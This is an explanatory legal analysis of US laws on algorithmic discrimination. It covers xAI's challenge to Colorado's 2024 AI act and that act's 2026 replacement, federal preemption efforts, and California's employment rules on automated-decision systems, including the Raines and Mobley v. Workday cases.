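Colorado's act was more vulnerable to the department's argument than Title VII is, because the act didn't specify how large a disparity mattered or how a company could justify one. A cautious company might have evened out its results to avoid a dispute. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether disparate-impact laws are compatible with equal protection, a question Justice Antonin Scalia raised in *Ricci* in 2009. But if pressure to remove disparities were enough to make a law unconstitutional, Title VII's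 disparate-impact provision would be vulnerable too, and the Justice Department did not go that far in its June opinion on that provision.

The argument against the diversity exception was narrower and more likely to succeed, because the exception favoured some uses of race over others. Even if the argument had succeeded, a court might have struck down only the exception and left the duty of care in place.

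### The stay and the repeal

On the day the United States joined the case, the parties asked the court to suspend it. A magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, agreed on 27 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces his order, which does three things:

- It bars the attorney general from opening investigations or taking other enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking the law.
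- It gives xAI 28 days to make that request after the state finally adopts rules under the act or any law that replaces it. xAI must also amend its complaint by then if necessary.
- It suspends all other deadlines.

Chung granted the stay because nobody opposed it and it would save the parties the cost of litigation. He did not consider whether xAI was likely to win, so the stay does not support the claim that Colorado's act was unconstitutional.

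The order isn't limited to enforcement against xAI, and it covers "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205 enacted during this legislative session". That appears to include the replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Colorado adopted its final rules on 18 December 2026, for example, xAI would have until 15 January 2027 to file its motion. If the court then ruled on 1 March, the attorney general could act only on violations after 15 March.

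According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, the office must adopt the rules before 1 January. The office published a first draft on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that companies needed at least 12 more months to comply. He objected that the office had offered only a promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which would not bind it later. The court's order binds the attorney general, but it might last only a few months.

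As of early December, there is no report that the office has adopted final rules, so xAI's 28 days do not seem to have begun. Writing in *A view from DC* on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still expected the law to take effect on 1 January. The court docket, as updated on 16 November, contains no amended complaint, no request for an injunction and no ruling. The only activity it shows after April is a lawyer's withdrawal from the case on 2 October.

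The repeal removed much of what xAI had challenged, including the duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* confirms. To continue its challenge, xAI would have to show that the new law also harms it. Its claims about disclosure and conduct outside Colorado would be the easiest to adapt, because the new law still requires disclosures.

On 17 March, more than three weeks before the suit, a working group convened by Polis proposed removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to xAI's own account.

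### The federal campaign against state AI laws

President Trump singled out Colorado's act in Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, four months before xAI sued. The order said that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results", and xAI quotes the order at length. The order also created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the department's intervention could be the start of an effort to override state laws through litigation. The department's announcement of the intervention did not mention the task force.

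An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives that power to the Constitution, treaties and federal laws made under the Constitution. The president can tell federal agencies how to use powers that Congress has given them, but he can't replace Colorado's rules for employers with his own. An order can lead to lawsuits, new agency policies or conditions on federal grants, each of which needs its own legal basis. Weiser said he would sue if the administration withheld money from Colorado because of the 2024 act.

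The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue a statement explaining when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, the statement was due within 90 days. That summer, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft, and it accepted them until 31 July 2026. As of early December, there is no report of a final version.

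The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate. A company that secretly steers its model towards other goals may therefore deceive them, in violation of Section 5 of the FTC Act, even if it does so to comply with state law. The statement names Colorado's "recently revised" act as an example, although the state had already removed the duty of care. The commission says such a law is void to the extent that it conflicts with federal law.

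A company may be able to obey both laws by telling consumers the truth about how it has adjusted its model, a weakness in the argument that the commission almost concedes. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), written in March before the draft appeared, points out that Section 5 doesn't expressly override any state law. State consumer-protection laws remain valid unless they can't be reconciled with the federal law. A policy statement also lacks the force of a regulation, so a court could disagree with it.

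The draft also raises a free-speech problem. EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, argued in its comments that the draft would make the commission the judge of which AI outputs are accurate, in violation of the First Amendment. xAI had made a similar complaint about Colorado's law. If training a model is protected speech, neither Colorado nor the commission can freely tell a developer what its model should output.

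Civil-rights and consumer groups disputed the idea that reducing bias makes a model less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says the idea contradicts more than a decade of research. The effect on accuracy depends on the bias. Removing a proxy that doesn't predict job performance can make a hiring model more accurate, but forcing equal pass rates can make it less accurate if the groups differ in relevant experience. The commission would have to identify which kind of change a state law required before it could call the result deceptive.

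### Preemption in the next Congress

Congress, unlike the president, could pass a statute that expressly overrides, or preempts, state AI laws. On 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to do so in a legislative framework, saying a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would hold back American innovation. Several members had introduced bills for a national standard, but Congress had not passed any when xAI sued in April.

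Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, so a bill that only removed state protections against discrimination would have little chance of passing. But some Democrats want a national law. In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and Senator Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, said they hoped Colorado's act would encourage federal policymakers to create a national framework, and that they didn't intend it to become one of 50 separate systems. A compromise might combine federal duties with limits on state AI laws. It would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

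The effect on algorithmic discrimination laws would depend on the statute's wording. A statute that preempted only laws written specifically for AI could override Colorado's replacement law and New York City's audit requirement, but it could still let Massachusetts bring another case like the one against Earnest, which relied on ordinary consumer and credit law.

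## Colorado's 2026 replacement law

The law that replaced Colorado's 2024 act requires companies to explain automated decisions, but not to look for discrimination in them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions that companies make on or after 1 January 2027. Developers must document their systems. Deployers must notify people, explain adverse decisions, and offer error correction and human review. The act does not define algorithmic discrimination. It leaves discrimination to the state's older laws and adds rules on how developers and deployers share liability under them.

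### Covered ADMT

The act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Most duties apply only to *covered* ADMT, which is ADMT that a company uses to materially influence a consequential decision.

The act covers consequential decisions in the same fields as the 2024 act, such as employment, housing and lending, but drops legal services. Some fields have large exemptions. Insurers subject to Colorado's 2021 law on external data count as compliant in their insurance business. Colorado hospitals subject to federal health-privacy law must give patients a general notice about advanced technologies, but most of the act applies to them only as employers. Small businesses are not exempt, and Zweifel-Keegan points out that the act also applies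 to nonprofits.

To "materially influence" a decision, an output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome. The listed ways of affecting the outcome include ranking, scoring, recommending and narrowing the options. For example, a tenant-screening score materially influences the decision if the landlord rejects every applicant who scores below 60, but software that only schedules viewings does not.

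The 2024 act covered an output if it could alter the outcome, but the 2026 law requires that it actually affect the outcome. A manager who decided to reject an applicant before seeing her score could therefore argue that the score had no influence. Colorado's test is still broader than the one in California's privacy rules, which apply only when no human is meaningfully involved.

The act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate or present information for human review. A language model's summary of a rental application could therefore fall outside the law if it only presents information such as the applicant's income and last two addresses. If the summary adds "likely to pay late", it also makes a prediction, and the exclusion would not protect a landlord who relied on it. The act doesn't address a summary that influences a decision by leaving something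 out.

### What developers must document

A developer must make the following available to each deployer of its covered ADMT:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them
- its known limitations and risks, including when a deployer should not use it
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review
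- the information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers

A developer that withholds information to protect a trade secret must tell the deployer it is doing so, which the 2024 act did not require. Developers must also notify deployers, within a reasonable time, of any update likely to materially affect the system's outputs. Public release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer to them directly.

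These provisions do not require a developer to test its system. A developer that has never compared scores by race has no known disparity to disclose, so it may be better off not checking. The Colorado Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, asked in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or say that they had done none. The draft rules published with the notice in August included neither requirement.

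### One rejected tenant

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment in Aurora in February 2027. The landlord, a company with 12 employees, uses a vendor's software to score applicants out of 100 and rejects anyone below 60. She scores 48, mainly because a court records database lists an eviction case against someone else with her name.

Before using the software, the landlord must give her a clear notice that it uses covered ADMT and instructions for finding out more. A link close to the application form is enough. The notice doesn't have to describe what the software measures.

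The landlord rejects her on 1 March. By 31 March it must send her a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it, and an explanation of her rights. It must also give her a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data involved. It must provide these further details only to the extent that the vendor has supplied the necessary information.

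Unlike its predecessor, the act does not expressly require the landlord to give its main reasons. The landlord might comply by writing that a screening score contributed to the rejection, without mentioning the eviction case. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require the landlord to state the principal reasons, the applicant's score, the data behind the score, and any factor that led to automatic denial. The landlord could not simply cite its internal policies.

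Under the draft, a landlord that can't accurately explain how the software influenced the decision would break the law. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI-assisted hiring and employment decisions* warns employers that not knowing would be no excuse. This rule could be hard to meet with software built on a large language model, because the model can write a fluent reason for a score of 48 that may not reflect how it arrived at the score.

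The tenant asks for her data and discovers the eviction case. She can have it removed because she has a right to correct inaccurate facts. That right doesn't cover opinions, predictions or scores, so she can't demand a score of 75. The August draft would require the landlord to accept her word if the landlord had obtained the record elsewhere and had no documents to support it. If she asked for reconsideration, the landlord would have to repeat the decision with the corrected data and send her the result.

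She can also request human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind the output and its limitations. Here the primary evidence might be the court file, which would show a different date of birth.

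The landlord has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act doesn't define. The August draft lists seven factors, including the harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and the deployer's size, and requires the deployer to prove that a review would be unreasonable. It presumes that review is reasonable after a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", and gives the example of a company that refuses to renew a low-income resident's lease. The Aurora applicant has a weaker case for the presumption, because she might find another apartment. But reading one court file costs so little that the landlord would have trouble justifying a refusal.

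Even if the review succeeds, another tenant may already have moved in. If she requests the review on 5 April, the August draft would give the landlord until 20 May to respond, 80 days after the rejection. The draft would suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible", but the act does not require the landlord to hold the apartment.

An employer that used software to reject 1,950 of 2,000 applicants would need 650 hours to review every rejection at 20 minutes each. It would have a much better argument than the landlord that full review isn't commercially reasonable. If only a tenth of those rejected asked for review, the work would take 65 hours, and the argument would be weaker.

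### What the legislature removed

The tenant would learn a good deal about her own application, but not whether the software rejects Black or disabled applicants more often than others. The legislature removed the duty of reasonable care, along with the impact assessments, risk-management programmes and yearly reviews that might have revealed such a pattern. It also removed the requirements that companies publish statements and report to the attorney general, and the presumption and defence that protected careful companies.

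Under the new act, deployers must keep records for three years to show that they complied with the act, mainly its requirements on notices and consumer rights. A landlord could have records showing full compliance and still use software that disadvantages a protected group without justification.

### Which upstream companies are covered

The 2024 act left unclear whether the company behind a general-purpose model was responsible for a vendor's product. Senate Bill 26-189 addresses this more directly through its definition of a developer and several exclusions.

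Developers include any company that makes a component "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" for use in a covered ADMT. A model provider that signs a contract with the Aurora vendor for tenant screening is therefore a developer, even though the vendor builds the finished product.

The provider is not a developer if the vendor integrates the model into a covered ADMT without the provider's "actual knowledge", even if the provider could easily have found out. Many customers buy access to a language model through an automated sign-up, and the provider may not know what they build with it. The rule gives providers a reason to limit what they ask customers. The act's definition of a material update uses the stricter phrase "knows or reasonably should know", so the legislature seems to have chosen the weaker "actual knowledge" standard deliberately.

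The act also leaves unclear whether the provider must know about the particular product or only that some customers use its model for this kind of work. xAI, for example, alleged in its lawsuit that recruiters and mortgage brokers use Grok, but it may not know about every vendor that builds on the model.

A company also does not have a developer's duties if an unaffiliated company modifies its system in a way that changes the intended or advertised use. If a provider sells a model for drafting letters and a vendor fine-tunes it to score tenants, the vendor is the developer. If the provider's documentation already recommends the model for scoring tenants, the vendor has not changed the model's use and the exclusion doesn't apply. If the vendor only writes a prompt for the model, a court would have to decide whether that modifies the system at all.

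The definition of ADMT has a separate exclusion for chatbots, meaning technology that communicates with consumers in natural language. To qualify, a chatbot must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and it must have an acceptable use policy that prohibits using its output in such a decision. The 2024 exclusion required only a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

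The Aurora landlord might ignore such a policy and ask a chatbot whether to accept an applicant. If "a person" means only the provider, the chatbot is still not ADMT, and the landlord owes the applicant no notice, explanation or review. If the phrase includes the landlord, who plainly intends to use the chatbot for the decision, the exclusion no longer applies and the landlord is a deployer. The second reading fits the text and purpose of the act better. Under the first, landlords could avoid their duties by breaking the provider's rules.

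The provider has further protection under either reading, because a developer owes documents only for uses for which the system was marketed, configured, sold, licensed or the like. These are the likely results in four common situations:

| What happens | Is the model provider covered as a developer? | Who else has duties? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider contracts with a vendor to supply a model for tenant screening | Yes | The vendor and the landlord |
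| A vendor builds a screening product on the model without the provider's knowledge | No | The vendor and the landlord |
| A vendor fine-tunes a letter-drafting model to score tenants | Probably not, because the vendor changed its use | The vendor and the landlord |
| A landlord uses a chatbot in breach of a policy that bans consequential decisions | Probably not | Probably the landlord |

Unlike the failed 2025 amendment, the new act has no exemption for open model weights. However, a provider that releases weights publicly will rarely know who has used them to build a screening product.

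### Liability for discrimination

Section 1707 provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, for unlawful discrimination arising from a decision that covered ADMT materially influenced.

It is uncertain how much this adds to developers' liability. Discrimination laws mainly regulate the employers, landlords and lenders who make decisions, not the companies that sell them software. A rejected tenant could argue that section 1707 extends liability to the software vendor. The vendor could answer that the same act creates no "new private right of action", so the tenant must still show that the older law covers software companies. Read on its own, section 1707 better supports the tenant, since the legislature had little reason to name developers if they could never be liable, but the vendor's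 answer is serious.

If both companies are liable, the court must divide responsibility according to their relative fault. For example, if the court awards the tenant $100,000 and finds the landlord 70% at fault and the vendor 30%, the landlord would owe $70,000 and the vendor $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the tenant could collect the full amount from either company. The act does not create joint and several liability but preserves it where existing law allows it. Where existing law does not, the tenant would lose $30,000 if the vendor went bankrupt.

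Fault will be hard to divide in a disparate-impact case. The vendor may have chosen a variable that is a proxy for race, while the landlord chose the cut-off that turned a modest difference in scores into a large difference in rejections. The act provides no method for comparing the two choices.

A developer is liable under section 1707 only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented, advertised or contracted for, and the system materially influenced the unlawful decision. If a developer sold software only to predict late payment, and a landlord used it to decide which families to evict, the developer would have a strong defence. The landlord would remain liable for its own conduct, and complying with the act's notice requirements is no defence to a discrimination claim.

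The act also limits indemnity clauses, in which one company agrees to cover another's legal losses. Software vendors can use them to pass the cost of a lawsuit to their customers. Under section 1707, a clause is void if it protects a developer or deployer from discrimination damages caused by that company's own acts or omissions. In the example, the vendor couldn't use its contract to make the landlord pay the vendor's $30,000 share. The ban doesn't protect a landlord that used the software for an unintended purpose if the vendor had supplied the required documents. Both companies may still buy insurance against these losses.

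The ban matters most where a large supplier dictates terms to a small customer. But it applies only to liability for discrimination under state law, and a model provider that isn't a developer has no such liability to pass on.

### Enforcement

Only the attorney general can enforce the documentation, notice, correction and review requirements. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. The tenant can't sue the landlord for failing to send an explanation, but she keeps any claim she has under other laws.

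If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the office must first notify the company and allow it 60 days to fix the problem. The office can skip this step if the company violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. A landlord that sends a missing explanation on day 59 would usually avoid a penalty, although the tenant would have lost almost two months. The right to cure expires on 1 January 2030. Each year from January 2028 until then, the attorney general must report how many cases the office has filed, how many cure periods it has offered, and how many companies failed to use them.

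The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time position. With so little extra staff, the department will probably rely on complaints, as New York City's office did, although people rejected in Colorado should at least receive a letter they can base a complaint on.

### When an output counts

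The attorney general's office had to turn the phrase "materially influence" into something companies could apply. In August, the Colorado Department of Law proposed two alternative standards, which differ mainly on how important an output must be:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as de minimis | A trifling, trivial or incidental factor | Any factor that is not a substantial one |
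| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count if the others played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that can rebut the presumption | For example, a judgement recorded before the decision-maker saw the output | Independent review of other substantial information by someone with the authority and knowledge to decide |

Under both standards, an output such as a score or recommendation would be presumed to materially influence a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and it was consistent with the outcome. According to Fisher Phillips, this presumption would cover most résumé-ranking software and applicant-screening tools used in hiring.

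The office published an interim draft on 6 October, about two weeks later than it had announced. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, reports that the draft adopted Standard 2 and kept the presumption. The draft also allows a company to rebut the presumption with evidence that it consistently applies hard cut-offs.

Crenshaw welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but objected to the presumption, arguing that it confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a property manager reads 200 applications, ignores the software's scores, and happens to agree with them in 180 cases. The presumption would apply to those 180 decisions, even though the software changed none of them. This would happen more often with more accurate software.

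This describes the presumption's reach fairly, but the landlord can rebut the presumption and is the only party with the evidence to do so. A rejected tenant can't know whether the manager read her references or glanced at the score. Without the presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the manager was thinking. The landlord has to keep a record of how the manager decided, which is a real burden but manageable in most rental offices.

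Standard 2 has a more serious problem, because it treats factors that are far from trivial as "de minimis". If a landlord gives a score 30% of the weight and a manager's assessment of income and references 70%, the score clearly counts under Standard 1. Under Standard 2 the landlord could argue that it doesn't, although 30% is enough to decide many close cases. New York City's narrow definition similarly let employers avoid its audit requirement. A court might conclude that Standard 2 conflicts with the statute, which excludes only de minimis factors and "incidental, trivial, or clerical uses".

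EPIC, the privacy group, also objected that the draft rules were too weak. Its counsel, Kara Williams, testified at the 26 October hearing that many of them would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". That criticism could apply to Standard 2.

### Data sources and human review

The August draft would require deployers to name every source of personal data, including the original source behind a data broker. The October draft kept the requirement to name sources and added a presumption that a deployer knows where its vendor obtained the data. Crenshaw argued that this goes beyond the statute and may be impossible for companies with many suppliers. He wanted deployers to disclose only categories, such as "public records".

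His objection about tracing data through several suppliers has some merit, since a landlord with 12 employees may be unable to do it. But the act requires disclosing the "sources" of data as well as its categories. If the landlord told the Aurora applicant only that it had used "public records", she wouldn't know which database contained the false eviction case, and the next landlord might find the same record.

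Crenshaw also objected to giving people their final scores, arguing that they could use the scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. One applicant's score reveals very little about a model, but a company that collected thousands might learn more.

The August draft would require human review to be done, "whenever feasible", by someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The reviewer could not use ADMT in the review. If a shop's system rejects a customer for a store credit card because her credit score is below the threshold, the reviewer could simply confirm that the system worked correctly. If the system lacked important information, as in the lease example, the reviewer would have to consider the new evidence.

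Crenshaw said the October version was still too prescriptive, because the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence, not default to the output, and have enough information to understand it. The ban on using ADMT in a review does go further than the statute's text.

### Midstream developers

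The August draft has a rule for a "midstream developer", a company that builds a covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to others. Byte Back (2026) describes the rule as an extension of the act's obligations. Such a company would already be a developer of its own product, so the rule mainly adds a duty to obtain documents from the companies that made its components and pass those documents on.

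The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' large language models and sells it to customers, who add their own data. The company must obtain the developer documentation for each ADMT component "to the extent possible". It must make this documentation available to its customers if it markets or sells the application for consequential decisions. The example implies that the office considers a language model inside such a product to be ADMT itself, which a model provider might dispute.

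In the Aurora case, the vendor would ask the model provider for its documents, which might cover the model's known limitations and the categories of its training data, and give them to the landlord. But the rule places no new duty on the provider. If the provider isn't a developer because it didn't know about the product, it has no required documents to hand over, and the vendor complies by making a reasonable effort.

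Once the vendor states in its request that it uses the model to screen tenants, the provider can no longer claim that it lacks actual knowledge of that product. The provider could still argue that it never designed, marketed or contracted for the model to be used this way. It would lose that argument too if it continued to supply the vendor under a contract that names tenant screening as a purpose.

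The draft mistakenly cites section 1704 of the act, which covers deployers' notices, as the source of the developer documentation requirements, which are in section 1702. The August notice also left open how to treat a vendor that runs the software itself and sends a landlord or employer only the results. One of its questions was whether a staffing agency or the employer relying on the agency's scores should give applicants the required information.

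### The wait for final rules

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups pressed the attorney general on 26 October to revise the rules, citing conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to comply. Crenshaw asked the office to write its promise of lenient early enforcement into the rules, or to phase in the most burdensome duties. He also wanted it to publish an estimate of the cost to businesses.

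The promise to focus on egregious and intentional violations would help a company that makes an honest mistake in January, but the 60-day cure period already protects most companies that do. Attorney General Phil Weiser's term ends that month, so his successor will decide how long the lenient approach lasts.

The act takes effect on 1 January whether or not the attorney general has finished the rules, and there is still no report that he has. Davis Polk describes the start date as depending on him finishing them in time, but the enacted text contains no such condition. Without the rules, companies would have to decide for themselves what "materially influence" and "commercially reasonable" mean. The court order in xAI's case may delay enforcement by the attorney general, but it doesn't stop a tenant or job applicant from bringing a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, to which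 section 1707 will apply.

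## California's employment rules and the liability of software vendors

Colorado's new law leaves courts to decide whether the state's older discrimination laws cover companies that sell hiring or tenant-screening software. California courts have clearer guidance. The state's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA) defines an employer to include anyone acting as an employer's agent, and in 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that job applicants can sue some of these agents directly. Regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025 apply FEHA to automated hiring. Thousands of employers use Workday's software to handle job applications, and a federal court in San Francisco is considering whether the company acted as their agent when its tools allegedly screened people out.

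### What the regulations cover

The California Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under FEHA, held a hearing on biased algorithms in April 2021, proposed regulations in May 2024 and adopted them on 21 March 2025. Council members emphasised that they were adapting FEHA to automated systems rather than creating new law, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (2025).

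The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) defines an automated-decision system as "a computational process that makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, such as hiring, promotion or pay. Its examples include software that searches résumés for particular terms, directs job advertisements to targeted groups, measures reaction time with a game, or analyses an applicant's voice or facial expressions. The definition excludes spreadsheets, word processors and databases unless they make a decision about an employment benefit.

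Unlike New York City, California doesn't require a system's output to outweigh other criteria, so a recruiter who reads a language model's summaries of 50 applications before choosing whom to interview is probably using an automated-decision system. This broad definition burdens employers less than it would in New York City, because California doesn't require an audit or a notice to applicants when an employer uses a covered system. The main consequences are that FEHA applies, as it would to a paper test, and that the employer must keep records.

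Like Title VII, FEHA forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and allows a similar defence of business necessity. It generally applies to employers with at least five employees. California's regulations adopt the federal Uniform Guidelines, including their definition of adverse impact, so the state's test should remain in force even if the EEOC rescinds the Guidelines.

The regulations also forbid discrimination through a proxy, which they define as a characteristic "closely correlated" with a protected one. An employer that uses a proxy can still raise any available defence.

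Some of the most specific provisions concern disability and religion. A game that measures reaction time could give a lower score to an applicant with arthritis, so the employer may have to offer her another way to show her skills. A game or test that elicits information about a disability may also be an unlawful medical inquiry, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). If software ranks applicants by the hours they can work and this disadvantages people who observe a sabbath, the employer must show business necessity and give applicants a way to request an accommodation.

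### Four years of records

Employers must keep personnel records for four years, up from two. These records now include the data that goes into an automated-decision system, its outputs, and any data used to develop or customise it for a particular employer. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

The regulations also require employers to keep data on each applicant's race, sex and national origin, separately from the application. An applicant's lawyer could combine these data with the system's outputs to calculate selection rates for a job filled three years earlier. Some applicants will decline to answer, so the figures will have gaps like those in New York's audits.

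The record-keeping rule probably doesn't cover the data a provider used to train a general-purpose model, because the provider didn't develop the model for a particular employer. The employer would have the résumés, instructions and scores, but might have nothing to explain why the model scored one résumé higher than another.

### Testing as evidence

California doesn't require employers to test their systems for bias, but evidence of "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", or the lack of it, is relevant both to a discrimination claim and to any defence. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and how the employer responded to them. The 2024 proposal described testing as relevant only to an employer's defence. The final wording also lets an applicant use poor testing, or the absence of testing, against the employer.

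Suppose three employers buy the same résumé screener, which passes 40% of men and 26% of women, an impact ratio of 0.65. The first employer tests it and traces most of the gap to a penalty for career breaks. Removing the penalty raises the women's rate to 36% without making the screener worse at predicting performance, so the employer removes it. The second gets the same test results but changes nothing, and the third never tests the screener.

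The first employer has raised its impact ratio to 0.90, which makes a claim harder to prove. If a rejected applicant still shows an adverse impact, the test won't excuse the employer, which must justify its remaining criteria. But the test would show that the employer looked for and adopted a less discriminatory alternative.

The second employer is in the worst position because its own report identifies both the practice that causes the disparity and an equally effective alternative. The applicant could also cite the report as evidence of intent, although knowing about a disparity isn't the same as intending it. The third employer hasn't broken any rule by failing to test, but the applicant can tell the court about that failure, and the employer would have to gather evidence of job-relatedness after she sued.

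This partly corrects a problem with Colorado's 2026 law, under which a developer may be better off not looking for disparities. But an employer unwilling to act on bad results would still be safer without them. The regulations also don't specify how much weight a test should carry. A vendor's two-year-old test on other companies' applicants would probably count for less than a recent test on the employer's own applicants, especially if the vendor had since changed the model.

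### Raines and the employer's agent

Kristina Raines received a job offer as a food service aide, on condition that she pass a medical screening by U.S. Healthworks, which screened recruits for many employers. She alleged that its questionnaire asked about matters unrelated to the job, including cancer, mental illness and hair loss. According to her complaint, the company ended the exam after she declined to give the date of her last menstrual period, and the employer withdrew the offer.

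Raines settled with the employer and pursued the screening company. A federal trial court dismissed her FEHA claim, holding that the act doesn't make an employer's agents liable. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court to interpret the act. Jenkins (2023), writing for all seven justices in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group*, answered that an applicant can hold a business directly liable as an employer's agent if the business has at least five employees and carries out FEHA-regulated activities on the employer's behalf.

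FEHA's definition of "employer" includes a person acting as an employer's agent, and the most natural reading is that the agent has an employer's obligations. The court had rejected that reading for individual supervisors in *Reno v. Baird* (1998), partly because supervisors could face financial ruin over routine decisions. Jenkins reasoned that a large company can afford legal advice and negotiate with its clients over who pays for a violation. He added that such a company is often the one most directly responsible, and can correct a discriminatory practice for many employers at once.

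He also relied on federal decisions. In *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), an appeals court treated a personnel board as the city's agent because it performed functions "traditionally exercised by an employer", such as evaluating and demoting employees. In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance & Annuity Association* (1982), another appeals court treated a company that ran a university's retirement plan the same way.

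Under *Raines*, the employer remains liable along with its agent. The court left several questions open, including whether an agent is liable when the employer controlled the conduct, and whether the rule applies to agents with fewer than five employees. It also didn't consider liability for aiding and abetting discrimination.

### What the council removed

The 2025 regulations build on *Raines*. They define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", to perform a function that employers traditionally exercise or any other activity that FEHA regulates. One example is screening applicants, including when the agent does it partly through an automated-decision system.

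The council had first proposed to name software companies more explicitly. Employers often don't know how a system works or what biases it has, the California Civil Rights Council's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) explained, because vendors treat that information as a trade secret. Several of those provisions are missing from the final text:

| Subject | 2024 proposal | Final regulations |
|---|---|---|
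| Agents | Named third parties that administer automated-decision systems for an employer's use | Cover anyone who performs an employer's function on its behalf |
| Records | Anyone who sells or provides a system must keep records, including its training data | Employers and other covered entities must keep records |
| Aiding and abetting | Applied expressly to designers, developers and vendors | Covers anyone who helps with an act "known to constitute" unlawful discrimination |
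| Employment agencies | Included companies paid to identify or screen applicants | Cover companies paid to procure applicants, employees or jobs |

Under the final text, a vendor must still keep an employer's records if it is an agent, because agents count as employers. But a court would first have to decide that the vendor was an agent, whereas the proposal would have required records from anyone who sold a system. Bloomberg Law reported that the council left it to the legislature to decide how much liability AI developers should face.

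### Mobley's case against Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features, and that all of them rejected him. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), he claims that the software disproportionately screens out African Americans, people over 40 and people with disabilities. He is suing under several federal statutes and California law. By suing the vendor, he avoids bringing a separate case against each employer.

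In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case. She held that a vendor can be an employer's agent under federal discrimination law if the employer has delegated to it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants. Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports her finding that Mobley had plausibly claimed that Workday's tools participate in hiring decisions. Lin contrasted these tools with spreadsheets and email programs, which play no part in deciding whom to hire. She dismissed Mobley's alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency.

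The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the brief cited EEOC guidance on algorithms in hiring, which the agency later deleted.

On 16 May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. People must opt in to a collective action, while a class action normally includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. The standard at this stage is low, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, and courts look at the evidence more closely if the defendant later asks them to break up the collective.

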